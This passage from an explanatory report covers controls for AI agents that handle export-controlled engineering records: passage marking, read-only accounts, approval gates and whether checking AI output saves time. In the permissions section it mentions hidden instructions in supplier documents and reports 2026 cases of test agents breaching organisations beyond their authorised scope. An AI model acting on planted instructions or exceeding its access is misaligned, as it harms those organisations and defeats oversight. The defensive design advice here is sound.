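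A March 2026 notice from the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees how federal agencies protect sensitive information, is broader. ISOO (2026) prohibits agency staff from entering controlled unclassified information into AI systems connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to environments that don't meet the standards for protecting it. The notice doesn't name export-controlled data, but such data can be controlled unclassified information.

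Running an AI system on a project's own servers avoids the upload, but the system's answers can still export controlled data. Under the NASA contracting rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Export control*, a contractor is responsible for getting the licences it needs to send technical data to a foreign destination or person. If a partner's engineer asks a shared AI agent about the valve and the answer includes a controlled drawing, that answer may well count as an export. The agent should therefore apply the permissions of the person who asks.

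In slides on export control in proposals, NASA recommends marking controlled pages, sections or paragraphs. Retrieval-augmented generation makes this more important because it cuts documents into passages, which can separate a passage from the warning on the document's cover page. We infer that a project should attach the marking to each passage before loading the documents, and that an answer should carry the strictest marking of any passage it uses.

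These restrictions protect data but reduce safety somewhat, as with the seal's data sheet, so someone with full access has to search the restricted documents by other means.

### What an agent may do

An agent that looks for affected documents only needs to read them. The safest arrangement is to give it its own account with read-only access enforced in the database. A prompt instruction such as "do not change any records" is much weaker, because the agent may ignore it or follow a contrary instruction hidden in a supplier's document. In 2026, agents that AI laboratories were testing went outside their authorised scope when OpenAI's broke into the company Hugging Face and Anthropic's models breached three organisations, according to reports by METR in August and Anadolu Agency in July.

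An agent with read-only access can still leak what it reads, for example by pasting a paragraph from a restricted document into a web search. An agent that works on such documents should have no internet connection.

If the project wants an agent to change records, it needs an approval gate, which NASA also recommends in Topic 8.25. For a trace link, this could work as follows:

1. The agent writes the proposed change to a separate queue.
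2. An engineer sees the old link, the new link and the reason for the change.
3. If she approves it, ordinary software makes exactly that change.
4. Version control keeps the old link so that the team can restore it.

Approval should apply to one specific change. If the engineer approves a request to "update the links for VLV-08", she has authorised changes that she hasn't seen. But if the agent sends her 200 requests a day, she will start clicking "approve" without reading them, so the project should also limit the number of requests or restrict the agent to records where errors do little harm. The agent should not be able to take some actions at all, such as closing an anomaly report, changing a hazard report or entering a signature. The details of this arrangement are also inferences.

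Controls like these also need testing. *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (Zafar, Carella and Mata, 2025) recommends validation practices and training for engineers, but also calls for research into whether such measures work in practice.

### Does it still save time?

Daniel Berry, a requirements researcher at the University of Waterloo, has a simple way to estimate how much checking a search tool leaves. In Berry (2026), in *Who’s Afraid of the Big Bad Imprecision?*, the share of the material that people still have to read depends on how common the wanted items are, and on the tool's recall and precision:

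share to read = frequency × recall / precision

If 10 percent of the items are relevant and a tool finds them all with a precision of 50 percent, people have to read 20 percent of the material. If only 1 percent are relevant, they have to read that much only when precision falls to 5 percent. Low precision therefore adds less reading when relevant items are rare.

Berry compares that first tool with one that has 90 percent recall and 70 percent precision. The second tool leaves only 12.9 percent of the material to read and has a better F1 score. He still prefers the first, because finding the last tenth of the relevant items is worth reading another 7.1 percent of the material. He is surely right about links to hazards, but he also notes that tools with 100 percent recall are rare in the literature.

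*Evaluation of Tools for Hairy RE Tasks*, an earlier talk (Berry, 2022), gives two conditions for a tool with low precision to be worthwhile. After people have checked its output, the tool must find more than a person would find alone, and the checking must take less time than a manual search. The invented conflict checker leaves 27 percent of the pairs to read, which saves a lot of time. But its recall is 75 percent, so it fails the first condition if engineers working by hand find 85 percent of the conflicts, as in Berry's 2026 example.

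The project would then have to do the manual search anyway. *Tools for Hairy Tasks* (Berry, 2017) cites a 1993 observation that analysts who use such tools naively either look at the output and then do the whole job by hand, or gain unjustified confidence from the output.

The change to VLV-08 is an example of the first result. With invented times, the cost looks like this:

| Task | Without AI | With AI |
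|---|---|---|
| The engineer's own search | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Checking the AI's 11 documents | – | 1 hour |
| Completing the record | – | 15 minutes |
| Total | 6 hours | 7 hours 15 minutes |
| Relevant documents found | 9 | 12 |

Using the AI added an hour and a quarter to the project and found three documents that the engineer had missed. The extra time was well worth it for a valve that protects the crew from fire, but nobody should describe it as a time saving. Dropping the engineer's own search would save time, taking an hour and a quarter instead of six hours, but the project would then miss the data sheet.

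The savings are more likely to be real where errors do little harm or ordinary software can check the result, such as formatting a verification document or finding the right page in a 400-page specification. Seres expects continuous checks of engineering data to offset the cost of the extra reviews. He may be right, since problems are usually cheaper to fix if found in the week they arise than at the design review. A project can test this by recording for a few months how long people spend checking AI output, how many errors they find, and how long the same tasks took before.

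From the start, the schedule has to include time for the checking. If the propulsion lead gets only an hour for the whole assessment, she will cut her own search first.
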